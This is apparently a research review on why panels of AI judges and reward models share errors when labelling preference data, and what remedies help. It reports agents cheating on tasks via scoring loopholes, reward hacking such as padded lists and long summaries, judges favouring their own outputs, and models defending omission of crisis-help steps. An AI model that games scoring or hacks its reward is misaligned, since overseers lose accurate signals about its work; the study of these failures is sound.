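Models are much less alike in some kinds of bad behaviour. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by exploiting a loophole in the scoring instead of doing the work. Averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The range across all 20 models was wider, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1%, Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

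A pool with models from both ends of that range would produce many comparisons between cheating and honest work. If one run came from GPT-6.2 Astra and the other from Gemini 3.8 Flash, exactly one would involve cheating about 63% of the time, assuming similar rates on the developer's tasks, though the judge might not notice. The cheating rates of Google's models differ by more than 50 points, so here too the company's name is a poor guide to how often a model cheats.

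Cheating rates alone don't show which tasks the models cheat on. Given their published averages, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash could both be cheating on the same tasks in as few as 14% of cases or as many as 51%. A low rate is more informative, because if a pool includes GPT-6.2 Astra, all its models can cheat on the same tasks in at most 0.8% of cases on average. That average could still hide a shared failure, since over 25 scenarios it might come from a single one in which Astra cheats 20% of the time.

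### Judgements with no right answer

Most of this evidence comes from questions with known answers, but much preference data involves tasks without them, such as writing a condolence note. The closest test in these studies is by Kim and colleagues, who had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions. The researchers rated 450 of the résumé-job pairs by hand and measured how far each model's ratings were from theirs. For two typical models, these differences had a correlation of about 0.65, and more accurate models were again more alike.

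That number is hard to interpret. If a human rates a résumé too low, every model will seem to have rated it too high, even if the models have nothing in common. When the human ratings are as noisy as the models', this effect alone would produce a correlation of 0.5. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings are subjective. The models may share a taste in résumés that people don't have, or the person who rated the résumés may have had unusual views, and we can't tell which from a correlation based on one set of human ratings.

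## Whether judges can see a failure that all the answers share

Even when a pool contains a good answer, a judge still has to pick it. Developers who don't trust a single judge can take a majority vote of several. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much that helps. Nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read pairs of sentences and said whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 pairs, and Kohli counted their majority verdict as correct, which is a firmer standard than the single set of human ratings in the résumé experiment.

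The judges' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.39, so by the formula for the effective number of votes, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Their majority was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. Kohli simulated judges who made the same kinds of mistakes at the same rates but voted independently, and their majority was right about 94% of the time.

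The judges' unanimous labels were less reliable than they looked. All nine judges gave the same label to 319 items, and that label was right on 90.9% of them, where independent judges would have been right on more than 99.9%. Every judge was wrong on 51 items, though independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. These figures imply that the judges all chose the same wrong label on 29 of the 51, so the votes on those items looked no different from the votes on the 290 that everyone got right. On the other 22, the judges were split between different wrong labels.

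The 94% benchmark is generous because the simulation sorted items into only three groups by how much people had disagreed about them, and treated all the items in a group as equally hard. Uneven difficulty alone makes separate judges fail together, as in Eckhardt and Lee's result about software. Using ten groups raised the share of the gap that difficulty explained from 6.8% to 13.5%, but no grouping by human disagreement can pick out items that are easy for people but mislead models. Some of the judges' "errors" may also be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, but the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

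Kohli repeated the test on 1,000 preference pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark in which one answer in each pair is known to be better. The nine judges were worth 1.99 independent votes. Their majority vote was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 99.5% for simulated independent judges and 95.5% for the best single judge.

The obvious fixes did little. On the sentence task, the three most correlated pairs of judges each came from two different companies, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each company lowered the panel's worth to 1.93 effective votes, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or estimating each one's pattern of errors, closed at most 11% of the gap. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, enlarged the panel to 32 models and still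 found only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. Changing the members of a small panel helped more. When they started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two of the top six with models ranked 15th or lower, the panel's errors became more varied and its accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

### The earlier case for panels

Panels had looked better two years earlier, when *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with a panel of three smaller models from different companies. The panel cost a seventh to an eighth as much as GPT-4. The table shows how well each judge agreed with human markers on three sets of factual questions, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

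| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Best member of the panel | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel clearly beat GPT-4 but did only about as well as its own best member, much as in Kohli's main test. GPT-4 did poorly partly because of the prompt. Telling it not to overthink raised its first score from 0.627 to 0.725.

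The judges in that part of the study could also read the correct answer and only had to decide whether the reply contained it, so a misconception they all held would have little effect on their verdicts. Judges of preference data usually have no such reference. Verga and colleagues did show that a panel reduces favouritism. On one set of questions, the gap between a judge's marks and people's marks varied across models with a standard deviation of 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone and 2.2 for the panel. Averaging removes this kind of error because the other judges don't share one judge's favouritism towards its own answers.

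### What the scores cannot reveal

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, made this distinction exact. For one prompt, they write the score that judge $j$ gives to answer $a$ as

$$s_j(a) = q(a) + b_j + e_j(a)$$

where $q(a)$ is the answer's true quality, $b_j$ is how generous the judge is towards every answer to this prompt, and $e_j(a)$ is an error that depends on the answer. If a judge overrates every answer equally, say because all of them recommend hot water for the wool rug, the excess belongs to $b_j$ and cancels in comparisons.

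Errors that vary from answer to answer can change which one wins. Suppose each has a part $c(a)$ that all $J$ judges share and a private part $u_j(a)$, and that these parts are independent of one another. As with any panel of correlated judges, averaging shrinks only the private part. If the judges are equally generous, their expected disagreement (the variance of their scores for an answer) also depends only on that part:

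$$\text{disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u)$$ With nine judges and a private variance of 1, the expected disagreement is 0.89 whether the shared variance is 0 or 10.

One might hope that a cleverer statistic could recover the shared part from the scores. Afrin and Shihab prove that none can, and the proof takes two lines. Take any function $h(a)$ that averages zero over the answers, add it to the true quality, and subtract it from every judge's error:

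$$\big(q(a) + h(a)\big) + b_j + \big(e_j(a) - h(a)\big) = q(a) + b_j + e_j(a)$$

The scores haven't changed, and neither has anything calculated from them, but the true quality has. The table shows this for two answers about the rug, with $h$ equal to −3 for hot water and +3 for cold.

| Answer | Scores from three judges | If the judges are right: quality, then errors | If they share a misconception: quality, then errors |
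|---|---|---|---|
| Hot water | 8, 9, 7 | 8, then 0, +1, −1 | 5, then +3, +4, +2 |
| Cold water | 6, 5, 7 | 6, then 0, −1, +1 | 9, then −3, −4, −2 |

In one case the panel correctly prefers hot water, and in the other it prefers an answer that is four points worse. Gorbett and colleagues' proof about true-or-false verdicts relies on the same kind of swap. The result means that measuring shared errors requires either information from another source or an assumption about how the errors behave. It doesn't establish that shared errors are large, or even that they exist.

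When the budget for expert checking is small, it is common to send experts only the items on which judges disagree. This finds errors that some judges make but misses errors they all share. Afrin and Shihab cite an experiment by Gleave and Irving in which choosing training examples by how much reward models disagreed did no better than choosing them at random.

### Why more candidates make a shared error worse

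A judge that overrates a rare kind of answer does little damage until such an answer appears. Suppose one answer in a hundred recommends bleach for the rug. It deserves 2 out of 10, but every judge gives it 10, and no other answer gets more than 9. A bleach answer then wins whenever there is one among the candidates, which happens in 4% of sets of 4, 15% of sets of 16 and 63% of sets of 100. These figures are the same with thirty such judges as with three.

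When errors are less extreme, the winner's curse still inflates the winning score, but searching also improves the winner. The next table assumes that true quality, the shared error and each judge's private error all follow bell curves with a standard deviation of one point. It shows how much better the winning answer truly is than the average answer, and how much the panel overrates it.

| Judges | Best of 4: true gain | Best of 4: overrated by | Best of 100: true gain | Best of 100: overrated by |
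|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 1.19 | 1.45 | 2.90 |
| 9 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 1.73 | 1.92 |
| Unlimited | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.77 | 1.77 |

A perfect judge would gain 1.03 points with 4 candidates and 2.51 with 100. Nine judges provide most of the benefit of an unlimited panel, but even an unlimited panel overrates the winner of 100 candidates by 1.77 points.

Afrin and Shihab prove a general version. If errors have tails no heavier than a bell curve's, the expected overrating of the best of $K$ candidates is at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$ plus the judges' average upward bias, where $v$ bounds the spread of the panel's average error. Going from 4 candidates to 64 raises the square-root term by a factor of 1.7. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) covers training as well as selection. It shows that when the members of an ensemble share a bias, the trained model converges on whatever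 maximizes their average reward, which includes that bias.

A small test on real models is consistent with this. Afrin and Shihab had five reward models choose among 32 answers to each of 120 grade-school maths problems. Averaging the five models' scores led to a correct choice about 3 percentage points more often than using a typical single model, and overrated the chosen answers less. But the average led to a correct choice on only 10% of the problems, although roughly 37% had a correct answer among the candidates. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly beat the plain average. The answers came from a very small model that is right only 3% of the time, so results could differ with a stronger one.

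### Reward models that go wrong together

Researchers had found the same limit in reward models some years earlier. In reward hacking, a language model in training earns a high reward by exploiting its reward model's mistakes. Averaging several reward models is a natural defence. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested this defence with reward models of up to 3 billion parameters. They pretrained five copies of a model that differed only in their random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same data.

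All the reward models were about equally accurate on held-out pairs, but they disagreed when choosing among new answers. Two models from different pretraining runs picked a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time. Averaging their scores therefore helped, and helped more when the models had been pretrained separately. The highest-scoring of many summaries beat the starting model's summary 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared its pretraining, and 90% with one whose members were pretrained separately.

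Some faults persisted in every ensemble. During reinforcement learning for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%. Summaries doubled in length and copied twice as much from the original post. A model rewarded for factual accuracy began to write short summaries that left out the numbers.

The lists are the most instructive case because people labelled the pairs and showed no preference for lists, which made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers. The reward models seem to have generalized in the same wrong direction on unfamiliar answers, where they had little data to guide them. Better labels on the same answers might not have prevented that.

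These ensembles had less variety than a developer could arrange today, since their members shared a design and were pretrained on text from one collection. The researchers anticipated a related weakness in their evaluation, because their main evaluator was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data. When they used a separate language model instead, they found more reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

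### When judges prefer the incomplete answer

The benchmark *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) shows how an answer missing from the pool can still lose a comparison after someone adds it. It contains 718 simulated conversations with people in a suicidal or self-harm crisis. For each one, a clinician listed what a good reply should do, such as recognising the danger or naming a suitable crisis service, and weighted each item by importance. Across 25 models, 35.3% of the replies that met every criterion for recognising the crisis missed at least one recommended step towards getting help. Most of these replies did offer some route to human help, but it was often generic.

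Nearly all the models usually omitted safety disclaimers. On criteria requiring one, 22 of the 25 models passed between 5% and 11% of the time, while one passed 85%. Judges comparing answers from those 22 would seldom have seen a disclaimer. However, clinicians gave these criteria little weight, and the software that drafted the rubrics had included such a criterion for every conversation.

Rein and colleagues then used the models as judges. They paired replies that had failed a criterion with clinicians' replies that met it, and asked the model that had written each failing reply which was the better message to send, without saying who wrote either. In a separate test, they told the model the criterion and asked which reply satisfied it. In 85.0% of the failures, weighted by the importance clinicians had assigned, the model could identify the reply that met the criterion but didn't consider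 it the better message. Only 4.1% were cases in which it couldn't tell the replies apart. Models still chose their own reply 92.8% of the time when the two were within 20% of each other in length, so length alone doesn't explain the preference.

When the missing item was a step towards getting help, 39.4% of the models' explanations included an argument that leaving it out was right. A preference pair labelled by a judge that favours the omission would teach the student to leave it out too.

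The models' choices can be read more charitably, because a reply can lack one recommended item and still be better overall, and Rein and colleagues leave open which judgement is clinically correct. Part of the preference was also about the clinicians' writing, since models preferred the reply that supplied the missing item 34.0% of the time when another model wrote it, compared with 10.4% when a clinician did. They chose replies from their own model family less often than replies from other families. Encouragingly, the models could usually apply a criterion once someone had stated it, but it is hard to know which criterion to state when the developers haven't noticed the omission either.

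### Judges that favour their relatives

Goel and colleagues found that judges give higher marks to models that make similar mistakes. Similar writing can earn higher marks too. Li, Sun and colleagues trained student models on answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B, then had the same three models judge the students against each other (*Preference Leakage*, 2025). Their leakage score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. If the average is 50%, a score of 23.6% means the student wins about 62% of the time when its own teacher judges and 38% when the other model does. The table gives results for students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

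| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same company, closely related model | 8.9% |
| Same company, older series | 2.8% |

The bias was close to zero between students of GPT-4o and Llama. It was also much smaller, at 5.2%, when the teacher only labelled pairs for DPO instead of writing the answers that the student imitated. The judges couldn't reliably recognise their own students' work, so they weren't knowingly favouring it. In a later test, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the leakage between GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, which suggests that style accounts for much of it.

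The LLM-jp-4 recipe could have produced this bias, since the judge had also generated most of the fine-tuning answers. But all the candidates came from one student model, so they had probably all picked up the judge's style, and any bonus for that style would cancel out. The bias would do more harm in a mixed pool, where only some of the models had learned from the judge's answers.

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) reports similar biases among models that read images. Twelve models captioned 4,500 pictures and scored one another's captions, producing about 1.3 million scores. After adjusting for how strict each judge was and how well each captioner scored overall, the researchers found that all twelve overrated their own captions. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a perfect score to one of its own captions that mistook wood for beehives and described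 a beekeeper who wasn't there. Models built on Qwen tended to favour one another's captions, and so did GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, although they come from different companies.

In this study, a panel worked well. GPT-4o scored its own captions 1.08 standard deviations higher than expected, while a weighted combination of five judges scored them only 0.23 higher and agreed with human ratings about as well as GPT-4o did. This fits Afrin and Shihab's account, because the judges favored different captioners. But the adjustment subtracts each captioner's average score across all twelve judges, so the measure of bias leaves out any fault that every judge overlooks. The study therefore can't rule out that the panel missed such faults.

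### What an outside anchor can recover

To measure an error that the whole panel shares, a developer needs an anchor, which is a source of verdicts from outside the panel, such as a program that checks maths answers or a textile expert for a question about wool. The anchor has to score the answers in absolute terms, not just rank them. The developer can then subtract the anchor's score from the panel's to see how far off the panel is.

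An error in the anchor's rating looks like an error that all the judges share. If the anchor rates an answer one point too low, judges who rated it correctly will all appear to have rated it one point too high. Let $\bar e$ be the panel's average error and $\eta$ the anchor's error, both with mean zero. The apparent error is $\bar e - \eta$, and if the two are unrelated, its variance is $\operatorname{Var}(\bar e) + \operatorname{Var}(\eta)$. If the anchor's error has the same variance as the panel's average error, the apparent variance is therefore double the panel's true variance.

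A second anchor fixes this if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first anchor and of the judges. The developer measures the panel's error once against each anchor and multiplies the results:

$$(\bar e - \eta_1)(\bar e - \eta_2) = \bar e^2 - \bar e\,\eta_1 - \bar e\,\eta_2 + \eta_1\eta_2$$

The last three terms vanish when averaged over many answers, leaving the variance of the panel's error. Afrin and Shihab recommend two anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a judge from outside the panel, because two similar models are likely to err together.

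Good anchors are hardest to find for open-ended prompts, where they are most needed. When Afrin and Shihab compared two outside reward models from different families, the models' rankings of answers had a correlation of 0.42 on maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Proving a limit on the panel's error also takes a lot of data. On maths, their method gave no useful limit with 80 pairs of answers, and they estimate that a precise one would need about 100,000.

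If the anchors share the judges' misconception, the estimate is too low. Suppose the panel's only error is one that all its members share, and each anchor has half of it. Each subtraction then removes half the error, so the product reflects only a quarter of the error's variance. If the anchors share all of the error, the panel appears to have none.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, worked out when a developer can correct for this. His model assumes one shared error that affects every judge equally and each anchor to its own degree. Let $K$ be the covariance between two judges' scores, $M_1$ and $M_2$ the covariances between the judges and each anchor, and $P$ the covariance between the anchors. The variance of true quality is then

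$$\frac{K P - M_1 M_2}{(K + P) - (M_1 + M_2)}$$

Suppose quality and the shared error each have a variance of 1, and the anchors contain 50% and 20% of that error. Then $K = 2$, $M_1 = 1.5$, $M_2 = 1.2$ and $P = 1.1$, and the formula gives $0.4/0.4 = 1$, the correct variance for quality. The remaining variance of 1 in $K$ comes from the shared error.

If a second bias affects every judge and every anchor equally, the formula counts it as quality. The add-and-subtract proof applies here too, because the anchors now share the error. Sunkavalli also provides a check on whether the model's assumptions suit a given panel. Both real panels he tried, one of human raters and one of models from six providers, failed the check. The correction has therefore worked in simulations but not yet on a real panel.

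### Whether human judges escape the problem

Kohli estimates that people judge more independently than models do. On his three sentence tasks, ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, and nine would be worth about 3.9 to 5.5. The nine models were worth only 2.2 to 2.5. Li, Yu and Li instead measured how well their 32 models together matched the split in human opinion on each item. The models did about as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people.

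Kohli simulated the human figures in his comparison by drawing ten labels per item from the pooled answers of the hundred annotators, treating each label as independent. Ten people who work for one contractor, share a background and follow the same instructions could easily provide less independent information. The comparison also favours people because it defines the correct answer as their own majority verdict. If most of the hundred annotators had shared a misconception, Kohli's method would have counted it as correct and marked the models wrong for avoiding it.

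Human labels haven't prevented shared failures in practice. People labelled the pairs behind Eisenstein's list-writing models, and the crowdworkers for HH-RLHF often preferred answers with dead links. Still, people's mistakes may differ from models'. Someone who has shrunk a wool jumper in a hot wash can correct a panel of models that all learned from the same bad advice. Adding a person to the panel may therefore be worthwhile even if people also share mistakes with each other.

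How much a person adds depends on what the developer asks. In *DistressBench*, three clinicians independently checked replies against specific criteria and agreed fairly well (kappa 0.64). Preference labels record overall verdicts, and when clinicians gave verdicts of that kind, such as whether a reply was safe and whether they would send it, their agreement was close to chance (about 0.05).

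## Whether sameness in the data limits the trained model, and what reduces it

Few experiments measure how similar answers in the training data affect the trained model. Zhang, Milli and colleagues ran the most direct one, reported in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026, first published in July 2025). They surveyed which answers people prefer, checked whether models write such answers, and tested whether a model can learn a preference when its training data seldom offer the preferred answer.

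### What people chose and what models wrote

The study uses two scales of values from the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. One runs from traditional values (such as religion, family and deference to authority) to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values (which put economic and physical security first) to self-expression values (such as individual autonomy and tolerance).

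The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and picked a favourite from four short answers to each. One was Llama 3.3 70B's ordinary answer. The researchers chose the other three so that two leaned towards opposite ends of a value scale, either traditional to secular-rational or survival to self-expression, and one was balanced. Choosing a secular-rational or self-expression answer scored 1, a balanced one 0.5, and a traditional or survival one 0. Each person's result on a scale was the average of these scores.

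People's scores varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had GPT-4o compare each answer with the balanced one. In English, nearly all the models' answers were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. The pattern was similar but less consistent in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models' answers moved towards traditional and survival values.

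According to the paper, the models' English answers match only 41% of human preferences. This figure is the share of people whose score on each of the two scales was at least as high as the lowest score any model had on that scale. It doesn't mean that people dislike most of what models write, since Americans chose the ordinary Llama answer 61% of the time and Indians 35%, compared with 25% for random picks.

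The main analysis leaves those choices out because the ordinary answer usually fell at one end of a scale, giving that end two of the four options. But leaving them out means the typical American has only about three choices per scale. Scores based on three random choices would have a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, so some of the variety among people is probably chance. The models' scores are steadier because they cover every prompt, and chance can't explain why nearly all of them lean the same way.

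For preference data, how often people get a choice matters more. When a model answered a prompt four times independently, on average only 15% of the sets of four answers included one with traditional values, and 30% included one with survival values. Making the models' word choices more random didn't reliably help. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes more generally that a dataset can have diverse participants and still let them express only a narrow range of opinions.

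### Writing the four answers together

Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. They achieved this by prompting a single model with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The rest of the prompt only explains how to mark where each response starts.

A model that answers four times independently can't take its other answers into account. If it writes all four in one go, each answer depends on the ones before it:

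$$P(y_1, y_2, y_3, y_4 \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x)\,P(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\,P(y_3 \mid x, y_1, y_2)\,P(y_4 \mid x, y_1, y_2, y_3)$$

where $x$ now includes the instruction.

Suppose a quarter of all answers are traditional. With independent sampling, 68% of four-answer sets contain at least one traditional answer, and 37.5% of pairs contain one traditional answer and one that isn't. If every set instead has exactly one traditional answer, every judge can choose it, and half of all pairs differ in this way. In the earlier formula for the share of informative pairs, $2p(1-p)(1-r)$, this corresponds to a correlation $r$ of $-1/3$.

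One of the paper's examples is the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" GPT-4o's four independent replies all began "Of course!" and asked much the same question. When asked to write four replies together, it welcomed the break in one, offered to talk through the task in another, suggested five minutes of work first in a third, and said in the fourth that life isn't all about productivity. The instruction had less effect on Qwen2.5 72B, whose four replies all still welcomed the chat.

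Across the models, the share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%, though the instruction mentioned neither. Some of the gain may come from such answers becoming more common overall rather than more evenly spread across sets. The study doesn't separate the two effects, but either gives judges more choice. The wording of the request probably matters, since when Schaeffer and colleagues asked for startling imagery, the models' language changed much more than their ideas.

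### What the trained models learned

To test whether the wider choice affects training, Zhang and colleagues took 5,463 training prompts from PRISM and prepared three sets of answers. They sampled one set independently from Llama 3.3 70B and generated another from the same model with the new instruction. The third was PRISM's original set, sampled independently from 21 models. For each set, a GPT-4o judge picked the answers that best expressed a target value, such as traditional values.

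The researchers then tried to teach that preference to two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, in four ways. They put ten preferred answers in the prompt as examples, fine-tuned the model on preferred answers, or followed the fine-tuning with either DPO or GRPO. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that scores several answers to a prompt against one another. On 608 other prompts, the same judge decided whether the adapted model or the original expressed the target value more strongly. The table gives the adapted model's win rate, averaged over the four target values and the two models. A win rate of 50% means no change.

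| Method | One model, independent answers | 21 models, independent answers | One model, answers written together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples in the prompt | 50% | 52% | 60% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 51% | 55% | 69% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 55% | 58% | 81% |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 53% | 56% | 75% |

Replacing one model with 21 added two to four percentage points, while having one model write its answers together added 10 to 26. Answers written together beat the 21-model pool in 31 of the 32 individual comparisons. The paper's claim that the methods "fail" with independent answers is a little strong, because a few models trained on the 21-model pool reached 60 to 65%. For traditional values, though, DPO reached only 55% with that pool, compared with 81% with answers written together.

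The comparison with the 21-model pool isn't perfectly controlled, because PRISM's answers are shorter and come from older models. But Llama generated both of the other sets, so the gap between those two columns comes from how it was prompted. GRPO also often needed a stronger penalty on the independent sets to keep the models from collapsing into refusals, and that penalty would have limited their gains. DPO used the same penalty for all three sets and still shows the largest gap.

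The cancellation argument predicts this result. When no answer was more traditional than the rest, the researchers broke the tie at random, which made many of the labels noise.

The judge was 80 to 91% accurate on the survey's labelled answers. On 120 pairs from the training experiment, it scored 86% on the traditional scale and 78% on the survival scale. Its mistakes can't easily explain the gap, since the same judge labelled the data and tested the results. But a higher win rate shows only that the judge rated the answers as more traditional, not that anyone would like them better. Zhang and colleagues also chose the two scales in advance, and a request for "diverse values" suits a test of values. They acknowledge that their evidence is weaker for the remedy than for the problem.

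This is still the best evidence that sameness in the candidate sets limits the trained model, at least when the sets lack an alternative. It isn't evidence about hidden safety flaws. Llama could already write traditional answers, though it seldom did so unprompted. But if a model has wrongly learned that wool can be washed in hot water, prompting it for diverse values may produce four answers that all recommend hot water.

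### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons. By their count, HH-RLHF has 169,352 and PRISM has 27,172. Each comparison in Community Alignment is one person's choice among four answers, all written by Llama 3.3 70B. In the first turn of a conversation, the model wrote three answers together, and the fourth was its ordinary reply. In later turns, it wrote all four together. The researchers told it not to begin with phrases like "As a X", which would have made the answers sound like caricatures.

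The 3,603 annotators came from the five countries the survey covered, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the same answers for each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where people disagree. Annotators also explained 44% of their choices in writing.

The dataset is better for finding missing alternatives than for finding shared flaws, because any misconception Llama has may appear in all four answers. As *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) notes, annotators marked only their favourite, whereas PRISM's participants rated each answer from 1 to 100. The favourite may therefore be the least bad of four poor answers, and only the written explanations could show this.

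### Other remedies and what they can reach

| Remedy | Blind spot it can reach | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Answers written by people | Missing alternatives and shared flaws | No direct test known |
| Ratings against a rubric | Shared flaws that raters notice | Indirect |
| Edited pairs | Known habits that judges overvalue | Mixed results in reward models |
| Planted flaws | Judging errors of a known kind | Good for measuring them, not for curing them |

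People can supply answers that no model in the pool would write. Before their main survey, Zhang and colleagues ran a smaller study with about 200 people per country. Participants could describe the answer they wanted if none of those offered suited them, and everyone wrote their own preferred answers to four more prompts. This is a fairly cheap way to find a gap the developers haven't thought of.

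Some datasets consist entirely of human answers. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes Stanford Human Preferences, which has 385,000 preferences between Reddit comments. A comment counts as preferred if it scored higher than another despite being posted later. *CommunityBench* (2026) also uses Reddit comments, but selects sets of comments that differ in popularity and emotional tone, and rejects comments whose embeddings are too similar.

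Human answers could expose mistakes that the models share, such as advice to wash a wool rug in hot water, because someone on a laundry forum has probably ruined a rug that way. They could also supply missing kinds of answers, such as a one-line condolence note. But there seems to be no experiment that compares training on human answers with training on model answers and counts the blind spots that remain. If human answers always win or always lose comparisons, the trained model may learn to tell human style from model style. Judges may also reject human answers, as models often rejected clinicians' replies to people in crisis.

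Ratings don't add answers to a set of four, but they can show that all four are bad. NVIDIA's HelpSteer dataset scores answers individually. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) converts those scores into preferences within sets of four, which suits its purpose but discards the information about whether a whole set was poor. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found a small benefit from keeping that information, but they didn't test whether it removed a particular shared flaw. Ratings also wouldn't reveal that a different kind of answer was missing, since four warm condolence letters might all deserve 9 out of 10.

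A rubric helps raters only with the items someone thought to include. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about tasks such as counselling. It also cites evidence that psychiatrists agree poorly when rating models' answers, even with a shared rubric, though clinicians agreed better on the more specific criteria in *DistressBench*. If the raters share the misconception, only an external reference will help.

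### Pairs that differ in one property

Editing an answer can create a difference that the pool didn't provide. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this for length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, five habits of model writing. To test reward models, they had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to exaggerate one habit, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other so that the side effects of rewriting would be similar in both.

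Three people judged each of 100 pairs per habit. Four reward models disagreed with the majority of those people on 39.4% of pairs on average, and on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness. The training data partly explain this disagreement. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer used a list, that answer won 65.5% of the time.

The researchers then retrained the reward models with edited pairs. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given habit, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and kept the chosen answer as the winner. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The gap between how often the reward models and people preferred answers with the habit fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Overall accuracy on RewardBench barely changed.

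The improvement was uneven. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases to overcorrection, because the original reward models had favored lists about as much as people did and sycophancy somewhat less than people did.

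The retraining pairs were also less controlled than the test pairs. The chosen answer was already ranked above the rejected one before GPT-4o made the rejected one worse, so a reward model could often rank the new pair correctly without learning anything about the added habit. A better-controlled version would compare an answer with an edited copy of itself.

The procedure skips any pair in which both answers already have the fault, and those are the pairs where a shared flaw would appear. A developer who knew about the hot-water mistake could instead correct one answer and mark the correction as preferred. The Index SLM team did something similar when it created refusals for a model that complied too readily. Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't test this kind of edit, and they retrained only reward models, so their study doesn't show what a language model would learn from the pairs.

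### Flaws planted on purpose

A developer can plant a flaw in an answer to test whether a judge model notices it. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with 2,092 questions with known answers. GPT-4o expanded each correct answer into a short explanation, then wrote a second version with a planted error: a false fact, reversed logic, an exaggerated claim or a missing qualification. Seven judge models then chose between the two versions.

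Most judges were right more than 90% of the time on most kinds of test, so the researchers also looked at 245 harder pairs that at least one judge had got wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge overall on these pairs, at 89.7%, but it caught only 59.2% of the omissions, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 70.5%. These rates aren't typical of ordinary pairs, because the researchers chose pairs that had misled a judge. But in another hard set, built without using the judges' mistakes, the two judges best at spotting omissions were among the three worst overall. A developer who picks a judge by its average accuracy may therefore get one that is poor at noticing what an answer leaves out.

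More worryingly, *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, found that four judge models labelled at most about a third of faulty solution steps as errors. It planted 60 conceptual errors in otherwise sound solutions. Each error misstated a rule or formula without changing a number. The judges saw each faulty step and, separately, the correct version.

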